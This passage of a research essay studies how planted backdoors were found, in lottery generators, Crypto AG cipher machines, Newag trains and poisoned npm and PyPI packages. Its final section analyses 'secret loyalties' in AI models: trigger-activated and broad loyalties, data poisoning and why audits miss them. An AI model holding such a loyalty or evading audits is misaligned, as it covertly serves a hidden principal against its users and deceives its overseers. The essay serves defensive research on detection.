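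If the maker planted the backdoor, even honest auditors can miss it because it is part of the approved design, as Juniper's 2008 weakness was. An employee who becomes suspicious may also have to report to managers who already know about the backdoor.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery numbers

The Multi-State Lottery Association, based in Iowa, runs games for American state lotteries and supplied them with random number generators, the computers that pick the winning numbers. According to Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015), 37 states and territories used the generators. Eddie Tipton was the association's director of information security.

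On 23 December 2010 a man in a hooded top bought a Hot Lotto ticket at a convenience store in Des Moines. It won $14.3 million six days later, but for almost a year nobody claimed the money. Then a Canadian lawyer called the Iowa Lottery with the ticket's serial number and said he had bought it, but the clothes he described did not match the store's security video. Shortly before the deadline, other lawyers presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize. The lottery refused to pay until it knew who had bought the ticket, and the trust withdrew its claim.

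State investigators took up the case and published the store's recording in October 2014. The hood hid much of the man's face, but the recording captured him talking to the cashier. People who had worked with Tipton, including employees of the Iowa and Maine lotteries, recognised the voice. Nextgov's *Lottery IT Security Pro Accused of Rigging Equipment to Win $14.3 Million* (2015) explains that Tipton's job barred him from claiming lottery prizes.

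The voice identified the buyer but did not explain how he could have known the numbers. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors had no altered generator to show the jury, and they suggested he had used a program that deleted itself afterwards. The defence argued that he could not have touched the generator in late December 2010 because he was in Texas. The jury convicted him of fraud, and he received a ten-year sentence.

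The technical proof came from Wisconsin, where investigators recovered an old generator. The ABA Journal reports that they reran past draws on it and got "the very same 'winning numbers'". On three days of the year, the program chose the numbers by a method Tipton knew. The Texas alibi therefore mattered much less, since someone who had altered the software long before a draw did not need to be near the machine during it. The findings became public in a criminal complaint against Tipton's brother Tommy, according to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016). In 2017 Tipton pleaded guilty and admitted writing code that let him predict winning numbers.

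An outside security firm had audited the Wisconsin machine. But according to an investigator's affidavit, somebody installed the code after that audit, so the firm had not examined the software that later ran the draws. Schneier pointed this out in *Hacking Lottery Machines*.

Repeating the audit might not have helped if the firm had only tested whether the numbers looked random. A tester who picked a day at random would have had at most a 3 in 365 chance of choosing one when the backdoor was active. Comparing the installed program with the audited version would have been a much better check, since it would have worked on any day. But that check would naturally be the job of an association's information security staff, and Tipton was their director.

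The wins also followed a pattern. The ABA Journal lists six large payouts linked to Tipton between 2005 and 2011, all from draws on 23 November or 29 December. They were spread over several states, so an official looking at one state's winners would have seen nothing strange. To spot the pattern, someone would have had to compare winners across states and know who Tipton's friends and relatives were.

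The first signal was an anomaly in the prize claim, which the Iowa Lottery found while checking whether the claimant was entitled to the money. The lottery had no reason yet to suspect the generator. Tips then identified Tipton, and an audit of the Wisconsin machine confirmed the backdoor. If Tipton had found a more plausible person to collect the Iowa prize, the lottery might have paid, as other states had done.

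### Crypto AG: suspicion without proof

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, was one of the world's leading suppliers of cipher machines, which governments use to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. More than 120 countries bought its equipment over the years. In 1970, according to the German broadcaster DW, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, signed a secret agreement to operate the company jointly. They had its machines weakened so that they could easily read customers' messages.

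The arrangement grew out of an earlier one, in which Hagelin agreed to keep his best machines away from certain countries. The Crypto Museum, a website whose founders advised the journalists on the case, calls this a "denial operation". Once the agencies owned the company, they could decide how its machines worked.

A few employees had become suspicious by the 1970s. In 1977 the company dismissed Peter Frutiger, an engineer who suspected it of collaborating with German intelligence. He had apparently repaired weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the NSA had complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The Syrians had no comparable way to notice the original weakness because, as with Juniper's altered constant, the output gave users no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

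Customers also became suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina worried that its enemies had read its messages and asked Crypto AG about it. The company sent an expert who was working with the agencies. He blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machines were unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company. Four decades later, Red Hat's engineers made a similar mistake with XZ Utils when they accepted the attacker's explanation of an error.

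In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion that the company's machines had been weakened, and held him for nine months. He did not know that they had been, but his interrogators' questions made him wonder. The company paid $1 million for his release and later dismissed him. Bühler and former colleagues took their suspicions to the Swiss press, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a detailed investigation of the NSA's role. Several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

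Confirmation came in February 2020, when the Washington Post published *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which drew on a leaked internal CIA history of the operation. The Post had worked with the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television. According to the text reprinted in the Daily Herald, the history named the CIA officers who ran the programme and the executives who carried it out. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, urged the CIA to declassify the 96-page history because the leak had already made the secret public.

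Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote "This isn't really news", because specialists had long known about the backdoors and only the documents were new. Measured from the purchase, the dwell time is therefore about 25 years if the Baltimore Sun's articles count as the discovery, and 50 if only the leaked history does. The difference mattered a great deal to customers, because in 1995 a foreign ministry still had to choose between former employees' accounts and the company's denials, and replacing every cipher machine in its embassies would have been expensive.

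Crypto AG is the clearest example of a backdoor exposed by tips at every stage. Employees and a salesman gave the first hints, journalists pursued them, and leaked documents confirmed the backdoor, much as Snowden's leak had changed opinion about Dual EC. The documents came too late to stop the spying, since the CIA had already sold the company's assets in 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The Swiss government could have acted on this information but did not warn the customers.

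### Newag: trains that stopped at rival workshops

Newag is a Polish manufacturer that also services trains. In 2022 a competitor, SPS, was maintaining Newag's Impuls trains for Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, when trains it had serviced would not start. RailTarget reports that when SPS coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half its trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable.

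Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zlotys a day, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, to examine the software.

*We've not been trained for this*, by Redford, q3k and MrTick, describes train code that simulated failures when it detected servicing attempts. The three examiners reported that some trains locked themselves after a certain number of days at an independent workshop, and that some replacement parts could also trigger a lock. The group examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24. In some of these, an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock, which suggests that the fault was not real. The examiners presented their findings publicly in December 2023.

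Newag denies planting the locks. It has argued that SPS serviced the trains badly and invented a conspiracy to avoid the penalties, and that nobody has proved Newag wrote the code. Newag also demanded that the trains Dragon Sector had unlocked be taken out of service, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair* reports that Newag claimed the workshops and examiners lacked a licence to work on the software. Dragon Sector replied that it had never heard of such licences and that an authorised workshop had hired it.

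SPS had a financial motive and paid the examiners, but that doesn't explain why they found locks in other operators' trains. Newag says in *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), its Polish-language account of the affair, that it cannot answer for faults caused by unauthorised interference with the control systems. This is a weak explanation for the original stoppages, because SPS brought in the examiners in response to them. Newag has since acknowledged in its lawsuit that the examiners did not modify the software in the trains' onboard controllers.

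It is harder to establish who wrote the code. Locks that disabled trains at rival workshops would have benefited Newag, but that doesn't prove Newag wrote them. Redford and colleagues say operators told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes. If so, Newag knew how to remove the lock, though a manufacturer might be able to reset a system without having sabotaged it. Newag's source code and its records of changes would be much better evidence.

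Newag has sued SPS and the examiners in the District Court of Warsaw. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that the company alleges defamation and gross copyright infringement. It is demanding almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. The first hearing took place on 28 August 2024, and no judgment appears to have been published.

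Poland's Internal Security Agency referred the matter to local prosecutors in October 2022, but they initially played it down. After the examiners went public 14 months later, the regional prosecutor's office in Kraków took over the criminal investigation, on suspicion of fraud and another offence. According to the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, the bureau's officers began examining a separate contract for 17 Newag trains in March 2024. No court appears to have decided who installed the locks.

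Under the rule used for Athens and XZ Utils, this discovery counts as an accident, because the mechanics who saw the first anomaly were servicing trains, not looking for wrongdoing. The outside examiners' audit then identified the locks. But luck seems to have played only a small part. The locks disabled large, expensive trains at a competitor's workshops, and the competitor lost money every day they stood still, so somebody was likely to look for the cause. Crypto AG's customers had no such reason to investigate its weakened ciphers.

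### What fraud examiners find

Three cases are too few to show how insiders are usually caught. The largest comparable body of evidence concerns occupational fraud, in which people steal from or cheat the organisation they work for. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases from its members, and its 2026 report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

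The figures below, from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), show how each fraud first came to light.

| First detected by | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Accident | 4–5% |
| External audit | 2–3% |

Routine checks uncovered most of the rest, including management reviews, which accounted for 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), well above the share for internal audit. Customers and vendors supplied 32% of the tips. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition of the report.

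These are shares of discovered frauds, so they don't show how likely each method is to succeed. An internal audit's chance of finding a fraud it examines could differ from 15%, because some victims may have had no internal auditors and others may have received a tip before the auditors looked.

Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees. This may be because powerful people can override controls and discourage questions. The type of fraud may also explain part of the gap, because senior people are better placed to produce false financial statements, and that kind of fraud also tends to last a long time.

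Fraud is an imperfect comparison. Fraud usually takes money that somebody else keeps track of, and a colleague may notice a false invoice or an expensive new car. A backdoor can copy information without taking anything its owner will miss, and understanding it may require skills that few colleagues have. In most fraud cases the employer is also the victim and wants to know, but Crypto AG's owners had ordered the backdoor, so a report to an internal hotline would have gone to the people responsible.

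The sample is also selective, because it includes only cases that were investigated and closed between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). It contains nothing comparable to a backdoor that stays hidden for decades. The 43% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of planted backdoors that tips would reveal.

### Why tips matter most against insiders

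The main argument for tips is that insiders can't control what former colleagues remember, even from a position of authority. Tipton was in charge of information security at the organisation that supplied the generators, and Crypto AG's managers could choose which expert answered a worried customer. A tip can also come from someone who knows nothing about the backdoor. The people who identified Tipton only recognised his voice, but that was enough to direct investigators to him and then to the right machines.

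A backdoor is also more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has an independent 1% chance per year of telling an outsider. With two people, the chance that at least one talks within ten years is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With fifty people, it is over 99%. Tips and leaks may therefore be least likely to expose a lone insider, as Jia Tan appeared to be. By contrast, a company that plants a backdoor in its own product usually needs engineers and managers to cooperate, or at least to ignore it.

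Crypto AG shows why this calculation can be too optimistic. Many people knew of or suspected the backdoor, but the agencies chose some of them for their discretion and the law bound others to secrecy, so their chances of talking were neither equal nor independent. Those who did talk achieved little. A tip that includes documents, or tells an outside examiner where to look, is far more useful than a general suspicion.

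The Newag case also qualifies the argument, because no insider tip has become public. SPS succeeded because it had the trains in its workshop, was losing money and could hire people who did not answer to the manufacturer. Outsiders can find a backdoor without an informant when it causes obvious damage and they have access to the product. If the backdoor works silently, they may not know to look for it until somebody tells them.

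Even a good tip can fail if it goes to the wrong person. In ACFE's cases, whistleblowers most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). That is sensible when a colleague is stealing from the company, but an engineer at Crypto AG would have needed to tell someone outside it. Whistleblower rules for AI companies have to deal with the same problem. ACFE also found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting system and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with such systems may also be better run in other respects, so the systems probably don't explain the whole six-month difference.

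## How much of the record is luck

Tips depend on someone deciding to talk. None of the four main discoveries began with a tip, but in at least three of them a small change in circumstances could have left the backdoor in place.

| Case | Dwell time | First signal | Was anyone looking for wrongdoing? | What confirmed it | What could easily have prevented discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2005 | About 7 months | Undelivered text messages | No | Ericsson's analysis of the switches' dumps | An update without a bug, or Vodafone dropping the matter when the errors stopped |
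| XZ Utils, 2024 | 33 days | Valgrind errors, then busy login processes | No | Freund's comparison of the release files with the repository | A busier test machine, or Freund forgetting the earlier errors |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | An alert about a newly registered phone | Yes | FireEye's reverse-engineering of Orion | The employee buying a new phone that week, or FireEye stopping sooner |
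| Juniper, 2015 | Over 3 years | Unknown | Unclear | Juniper's code review | Juniper retiring the product without reviewing it |

Two of the three discoveries whose first clue is publicly known were accidents. Three cases are too few to estimate how often backdoors are found by accident, and these three are famous. Famous cases probably include a higher share of accidents than a random sample would, because an engineer stumbling on a spy's software makes a better story than a scanner blocking a file.

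Noticing a trace of a backdoor was more common than investigating it until its meaning was clear, so the luck seems to have been more in the investigation. For most of the time that the XZ and SolarWinds backdoors went undiscovered, people had already noticed a trace of them. PostgreSQL's tests began to fail within days of the XZ backdoor's release, and the Justice Department noticed odd traffic from its Orion server more than six months before FireEye recognised the SolarWinds backdoor.

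### Mistakes, people and alarms

Calling a discovery lucky can mean that the attacker made a mistake, that the right person happened to be there, or that an alarm went off and someone chose to pursue it. Defenders can rely on some of these much more than others.

Athens is the clearest case of an attacker's mistake, and Vodafone did nothing to cause it. But the intruders had to keep changing a live system, so the risk of a mistake accumulated. If each change had, for illustration, an independent 5% chance of causing a visible fault, a single change would probably go unnoticed, but the chance of at least one fault over 24 changes would be about 71%. It was luck that the error came on 24 January, but it is less surprising that the intruders made one eventually.

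Freund is the usual example of a backdoor being found because the right person was present. One way to test such a claim is to ask who else was about to find the backdoor. Red Hat's engineers had also seen errors, but they had accepted a false explanation, so Freund would have been hard to replace at that moment. The right organisation can matter too, as with FireEye, which had the resources for such a long investigation.

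A discovery is lucky only in a weak sense when one person designed an alarm and another followed it up. FireEye had set up alerts for odd phone registrations, and the Linux developers had set up a check for mismatched files. The decision to follow up still involves chance, because most new phone registrations are legitimate. FireEye's discovery was close to routine if staff called the employee after every such alert, but fortunate if they called after only one in ten. Outsiders can't tell which, because accounts of a discovery describe the alert that mattered and leave out the ones that staff closed.

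Most discoveries involve more than one of these. In Athens, the intruders' mistake set off a failure report, and Vodafone chose to pursue it. But no one else seems to have been close to finding the wiretap. SolarWinds looks like the least lucky of the three discoveries, because three other investigations had already come close.

### More users, more chances

Many people have a chance to find a backdoor in a widely used product. To illustrate how much this helps, suppose the backdoor leaves a trace with probability 0.5. If it does, the staff at any one site notice the trace with probability 0.3, pursue it with probability 0.3 if they notice it, and recognise what it is with probability 0.5 if they pursue it.

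If there is a trace, one site finds the backdoor with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. The probability that there is a trace is 0.5, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.045, or 2.25%.

If twenty sites use the product and work independently, and there is a trace, all twenty miss it with probability 0.955²⁰, or about 0.40, so at least one finds it with probability 0.60. Halving that for the possibility of no trace gives about 30%, compared with about 2% for a single site.

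With a hundred sites, the chance of discovery is just under 50%. More sites can never raise it above 50%, because in half of cases the backdoor leaves no trace for users to find. The altered constant in Juniper's case left almost no trace that its customers could have found.

Assuming that sites work independently overstates the chance of discovery. Suppose that half the time a convincing innocent explanation, such as Jia Tan's false fix, misleads every site, and that otherwise anyone who pursues the trace recognises it. A single site's chance is still 2.25%, but the chance that at least one of twenty sites finds the backdoor falls from 30% to about 21%, and adding more sites can't raise it above 25%.

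### Package compromises in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on software packages test this reasoning, because thousands of machines may install a new version within minutes. Programmers download packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). In the cases below, attackers gained the ability to publish an established package and released a version with a hidden function. Some of these functions stole passwords or money and others gave remote access, but all were planted backdoors in the broad sense used here.

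| Package | Date | What raised the alarm | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and at least 16 others | September 2025 | A security company's scanner, and failed builds | Hours |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Crashed computers | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | March 2026 | Reports from people PyPI trusts | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios | March 2026 | Automated scanners and a network monitor | About 3 hours |

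The times for LiteLLM and Telnyx come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) at Google's threat-intelligence group give the period for axios.

The most accidental discovery was in LiteLLM, which lets a program use AI models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded a version that collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug made the malicious code keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, had received this version indirectly, through another program. His laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running, and he forced it to shut down.

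The engineer did not suspect an attack. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, which he asked to find out what had happened. Claude Code told him that the strange commands were not malware and attributed them to one of its own sessions running out of control. When he pressed it, it attributed them to an update to his code editor. He had photographed the screen before shutting down, so he was able to type in the first characters of one of the commands. A search for that fragment led to a file inside LiteLLM, 27 minutes after he had begun. He had the assistant confirm, in an isolated environment, that PyPI was still distributing the file, then emailed PyPI.

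FutureSearch presents this case as evidence that AI lets developers without security training raise the alarm much faster. The engineer works on machine learning and didn't know whom to contact, so the speed supports that claim. But the assistant twice gave an innocent explanation for the trace, and a less stubborn user might have accepted it.

This discovery depended less on the particular engineer than the earlier one did on Freund. When the engineer discussed the case on the forum Hacker News, under the name Fibonar, another developer replied that he had found the malware at about the same time and in the same way. This developer thought it might have stayed hidden for quite a bit longer without the crashes. A third described a laptop that locked up as soon as the package began to install, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. The discovery did depend on the attackers' mistake, but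 the mistake was so disruptive that it hardly mattered who noticed it first.

Users had downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times by then. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest, and it recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. A cooldown protects the people who use it, but if everybody had used one, no laptops would have crashed that morning, and discovery would have depended on people and programs that examine new packages before they cause trouble. The FutureSearch engineer wondered whether he was just leaving the risk to the next person. That is only partly true, because several security companies do examine new releases.

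The axios case shows how quickly those companies can flag malicious code. Programmers use axios to make web requests, and it has more than 100 million downloads a week. The attackers put their malicious code in a small separate package and then published a version of axios that installed it. According to the technology site Noqta (2026), a scanner belonging to the security company Socket flagged the small package at 00:05 UTC on 31 March, six minutes after it appeared. The poisoned axios came out 16 minutes later, at 00:21. Until then, a reviewer would have seen only an obscure package with no known connection to axios.

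A second company, StepSecurity, caught the new version of axios itself. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Behind the Scenes* that the company's AI-based scanner rejected the release, partly because it included a component that nothing in axios used. A separate monitor detected machines that had installed the release contacting a suspicious internet address, and the system paged the company's chief technology officer, who confirmed the attack within minutes. StepSecurity sells these tools, and security companies compete for credit, so it is hard to say who was first. But the discovery was not accidental, because the scanners existed to find malicious code.

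Getting the bad versions removed took longer than finding them. The StepSecurity officer posted a public warning on axios's project page, and the attackers, who controlled the lead maintainer's account, deleted it. He reposted it and they deleted it again, about 20 times. The maintainer's timeline in *Post Mortem: axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026) puts the first outside detections at around 01:00. Another member of the project contacted npm at 01:38, and npm removed the bad versions at 03:15. People outside the project knew about the attack for about three quarters of the time those versions were available. As at XZ Utils, the attackers controlled a place where people would report the problem, but here people had many other ways to warn others.

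PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted people and automatically quarantines a package when the reports carry enough weight. This system quarantined Telnyx without a human decision, but it took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM.

The chalk and debug attack could have been discovered in more than one way. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the Belgian company Aikido, which scans updates to open-source packages, found malicious code in at least 18 packages with a combined two billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. When Aikido contacted the maintainer, Josh Junon, he already knew a fake email had tricked him into giving away his login.

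The malicious code also failed on some older systems because they lacked a function it needed. In *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again*, Fortuna (2025) says the resulting build error was among the first public signals and calls it "a lucky fail for defenders". The code would have run without an error on newer systems. But an attacker's mistake matters less when other people are already looking. Aikido's scanner didn't need the build to fail, and Junon might have raised the alarm anyway.

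These attacks lasted hours, while the backdoors in Athens, Orion and ScreenOS lasted months or years. One reason is that anyone can download a public package and compare it with the previous version. Another is that the malicious functions started running immediately on many machines. Attackers may still be able to hide in a package for a long time, though.

### The backdoors nobody has found

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) describes a case that almost went unrecorded. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was studying the group behind the axios attack when it noticed a connection to an internet domain registered in 2025. This led it to discover that somebody had tampered with typo-crypto, an npm package with few downloads, in March 2025. The malicious code did nothing until it received a particular input. AWS attributes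 this attack and those on chalk, debug and axios to one North Korean group, with medium confidence.

If AWS is right, the same group's work lasted a few hours in three popular packages and more than a year in an obscure one, typo-crypto. At the start of 2026, an accurate list of the group's known attacks would have left out typo-crypto and contained only the attacks that were easy to find. Anyone reading that list would have concluded that defenders caught this group within hours.

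This distortion is the selection effect, and a second illustrative calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose there are twenty planted backdoors. Ten are noisy, meaning they cause faults or delays, and people find each with probability 0.6. The other ten are quiet, and people find each with probability 0.05. On average, people find 6 noisy backdoors and 0.5 quiet ones, or 6.5 in all. About 92% of the discovered backdoors are noisy, although half of all the backdoors are quiet. Of the 13.5 that remain hidden on average, 9.5 are quiet.

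Athens and XZ are poor evidence of how often backdoors cause faults, because they are famous partly for having caused them. It would be wrong to conclude from the discovered cases that backdoors nearly always cause faults, or that watching for faults is enough to find them.

The selection effect does not prove that many backdoors remain hidden, because the same record could come from many quiet backdoors or very few. The example assumed ten. If there were instead a hundred, each found with probability 0.005, or only one, found with probability 0.5, the expected number of quiet discoveries would still be 0.5, and 92% of all discoveries would still be noisy. But on average, 99.5 quiet backdoors would remain hidden in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Nobody could tell which case was true by studying the 6.5 discoveries more closely.

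The selection effect therefore justifies caution about generalizing from known backdoors to most backdoors, including about how long they typically go undetected, what share tips or audits uncover, and how skilled the people who plant them are. But it doesn't justify assuming that many backdoors remain hidden. That claim needs other evidence, as does the claim that few do.

Some discoveries did not depend on a fault. The leaked history of Crypto AG revealed weaknesses that had worked quietly for decades, and AWS found typo-crypto by tracking the attackers. These cases prove that long-lived, quiet backdoors exist, but they don't show how common they are, because leaks and investigations, like faults, don't expose a random sample.

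Auditing a random sample of products would come closer to measuring how common backdoors are. If auditors examined 300 randomly chosen products with a method that never missed a backdoor, and found none, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such products contain one. If their method missed half of all backdoors, they would need about 600 products to reach the same conclusion. They would also need to know what share of backdoors their method misses, which takes experiments like the one with students at Rice University. Even a good result would go out of date as attackers adapted, and AWS reports that attackers are already changing their packages to get past automated scanners.

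### What Mandiant's investigations add

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives much broader figures on break-ins of all kinds, drawn from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Most of these intrusions did not involve a backdoor planted in a product, but the figures show who tends to notice an intruder first.

| How the victim first learned of the intrusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
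| Its own staff or systems detected it | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation told it | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 14% |

Attackers who announce themselves are mostly extortionists. In ransomware cases, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Someone who plants a backdoor to spy has no reason to tell the victim. Victims detected 60% (52 ÷ 86) of the 2025 intrusions that attackers didn't announce, and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. FireEye detected the intrusion into its network itself, while most of SolarWinds' other customers learned about the backdoor from the public disclosure.

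In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets the rise from 43% to 52% as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens on their networks. That may be true, though Mandiant's clients and the attacks on them also change from year to year. The category also doesn't measure luck, since it includes both intruders an employee found by chance and intruders detected by an alarm that worked as intended.

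The median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote IT workers. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups. Espionage is the better comparison for planted backdoors, and three of the four main cases lasted longer than 122 days. That comparison is weak too, because a backdoor that lasts for years is more likely to become famous.

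The selection effect also makes changes in dwell time hard to interpret. An undiscovered intrusion has no recorded dwell time. Finding one that began a year earlier tends to raise the median, even though the defenders have done better than if they had missed it. A longer median may mean that intruders are hiding more successfully, that investigators are finding more old cases, or both.

Investigators also lose evidence when an intrusion goes undetected for a long time. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. Those that do will have deleted the records of roughly the first 300 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion by the time they discover it, including any that showed how the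 intruder got in.

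## What traces a hidden loyalty in an AI model could leave

Ericsson's engineers identified about 6,500 lines of rogue code in the Athens switches, and the Linux developers identified two lines in their case. An AI model with a hidden loyalty might contain no such lines. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A computer feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training strengthens the kinds of answers the developer wants. No programmer chooses the individual numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do.

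Written instructions also affect a model's behaviour. A company that runs a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of directions in ordinary language that comes before the user's first message. An investigator who obtains the system prompt can read it, and the company can delete an unwanted instruction. Weights are much harder to check, and Banerjee and Aarne note that tampered training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

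### How widely a loyalty is active and how freely it acts

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues classify hidden loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model. A narrow loyalty activates only on a particular trigger, such as a password, while a broad one leads the model to judge in every conversation whether it can help the principal. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from carrying out one action the planter specified to choosing whatever would help the principal most.

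In the following invented example, the principal is a hotel chain.

| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Active only after a trigger | Recommends the chain whenever a message contains a certain phrase | After seeing the phrase, looks for any way to help the chain |
| Active all the time | Leaves one rival out of every list of hotels | Favours the chain wherever it sees a chance, in travel advice, a company budget or a news summary |

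The locks in the Newag trains were a fixed response to certain conditions. None of the software backdoors described so far works like a broad loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies a behaviour, while someone who plants a broad loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what serves it. An analyst who has seen a fixed action once knows what to look for next time, but actions that the model chooses may have nothing in common except who benefits.

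A loyalty of this kind might also leave no trace like the phone registration that led FireEye to the SolarWinds backdoor. A model that acts on its own judgement might never need to hear from its principal, so there would be no contact from outside to detect.

Researchers have built test models with narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger describe the first in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought that models still lacked the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated kind of loyalty, but might soon have both. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) counts loyalties that are always active among the three most concerning attacks.

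### Where a trace could lie

| Possible trace | Nearest counterpart in software | Main difference | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Lost text messages in Athens, slow logins with XZ | Odd answers are common anyway | Users, each seeing only their own conversations |
| Written reasoning | A program's log of its actions | It may leave out what influenced the answer | The developer, and sometimes users |
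| Training data | Source code | Reading it doesn't show what the model learned | The developer |
| Records of who changed what | The change history of Linux or XZ | Very little | The developer |
| Internal activity | Machine code that analysts reverse-engineer | Nobody can translate it fully into readable steps | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

The faults in Athens and XZ were side effects of running extra code, but a loyalty in a model's weights adds no code. The model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word whatever its weights are, so a loyalty need not make it crash or slow down, although the model might take longer to answer if the loyalty led it to write more first.

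Outputs could still show unequal treatment of one party. Suppose a neutral model would choose the hotel chain over an equally good rival half the time, and a loyal one would choose it 55% of the time. A tester would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Freund needed only a few failed logins to see the delay that the XZ backdoor caused. The tester would also have to suspect a loyalty to that particular chain before running the test. And a model with no hidden loyalty may favour the chain because its training data contained many good reviews of it.

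Because a loyalty must have a beneficiary, testers can work through a list of likely ones, whereas a password could be almost anything. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider counts. At 800 comparisons each, testing the 25 would take 20,000 questions, which a computer could ask automatically. But the usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, so about one of the 25 tests would point to a loyalty even in a model with no hidden loyalty.

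A loyalty planted by someone unskilled might be much easier to see. Banerjee describes an experiment in which models trained on insecure computer code began to endorse violence in unrelated conversations. A planted loyalty could spread in the same way, so that a model meant to favour one dictator praised authoritarian governments in general. Such a side effect would be the closest parallel to the bug that exposed the Athens wiretap. Banerjee doubts that defenders can count on it, because it did not appear in two experiments with planted preferences.

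Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that keeps looking for opportunities to act on a hidden loyalty has to weigh them even when it decides to do nothing, so its reasoning might reveal the loyalty before the model has caused any harm. However, the written reasoning may omit what influenced the answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it.

People can inspect training data, but there is far too much for them to read it all. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of several sizes. If the training data contained a billion documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of those 250. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty probably takes much more data than a simple trigger,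 which would give reviewers more chances to find it, but nobody has measured how much more. Researchers have also passed simple preferences to models through data that appeared unrelated to those preferences, so even a careful reader might find nothing suspicious.

Records of the development process are the traces most like those in the software cases, because someone planting a loyalty still has to alter the data, the training program, the system prompt or the weights. If an intruder changes the finished weights, comparing their checksum with that of an approved copy will reveal the change, as the nightly check did for Linux. But if the loyalty entered during training, the approved copy will contain it too. Retraining the model for comparison would be expensive, and even two honest training runs seldom produce identical weights.

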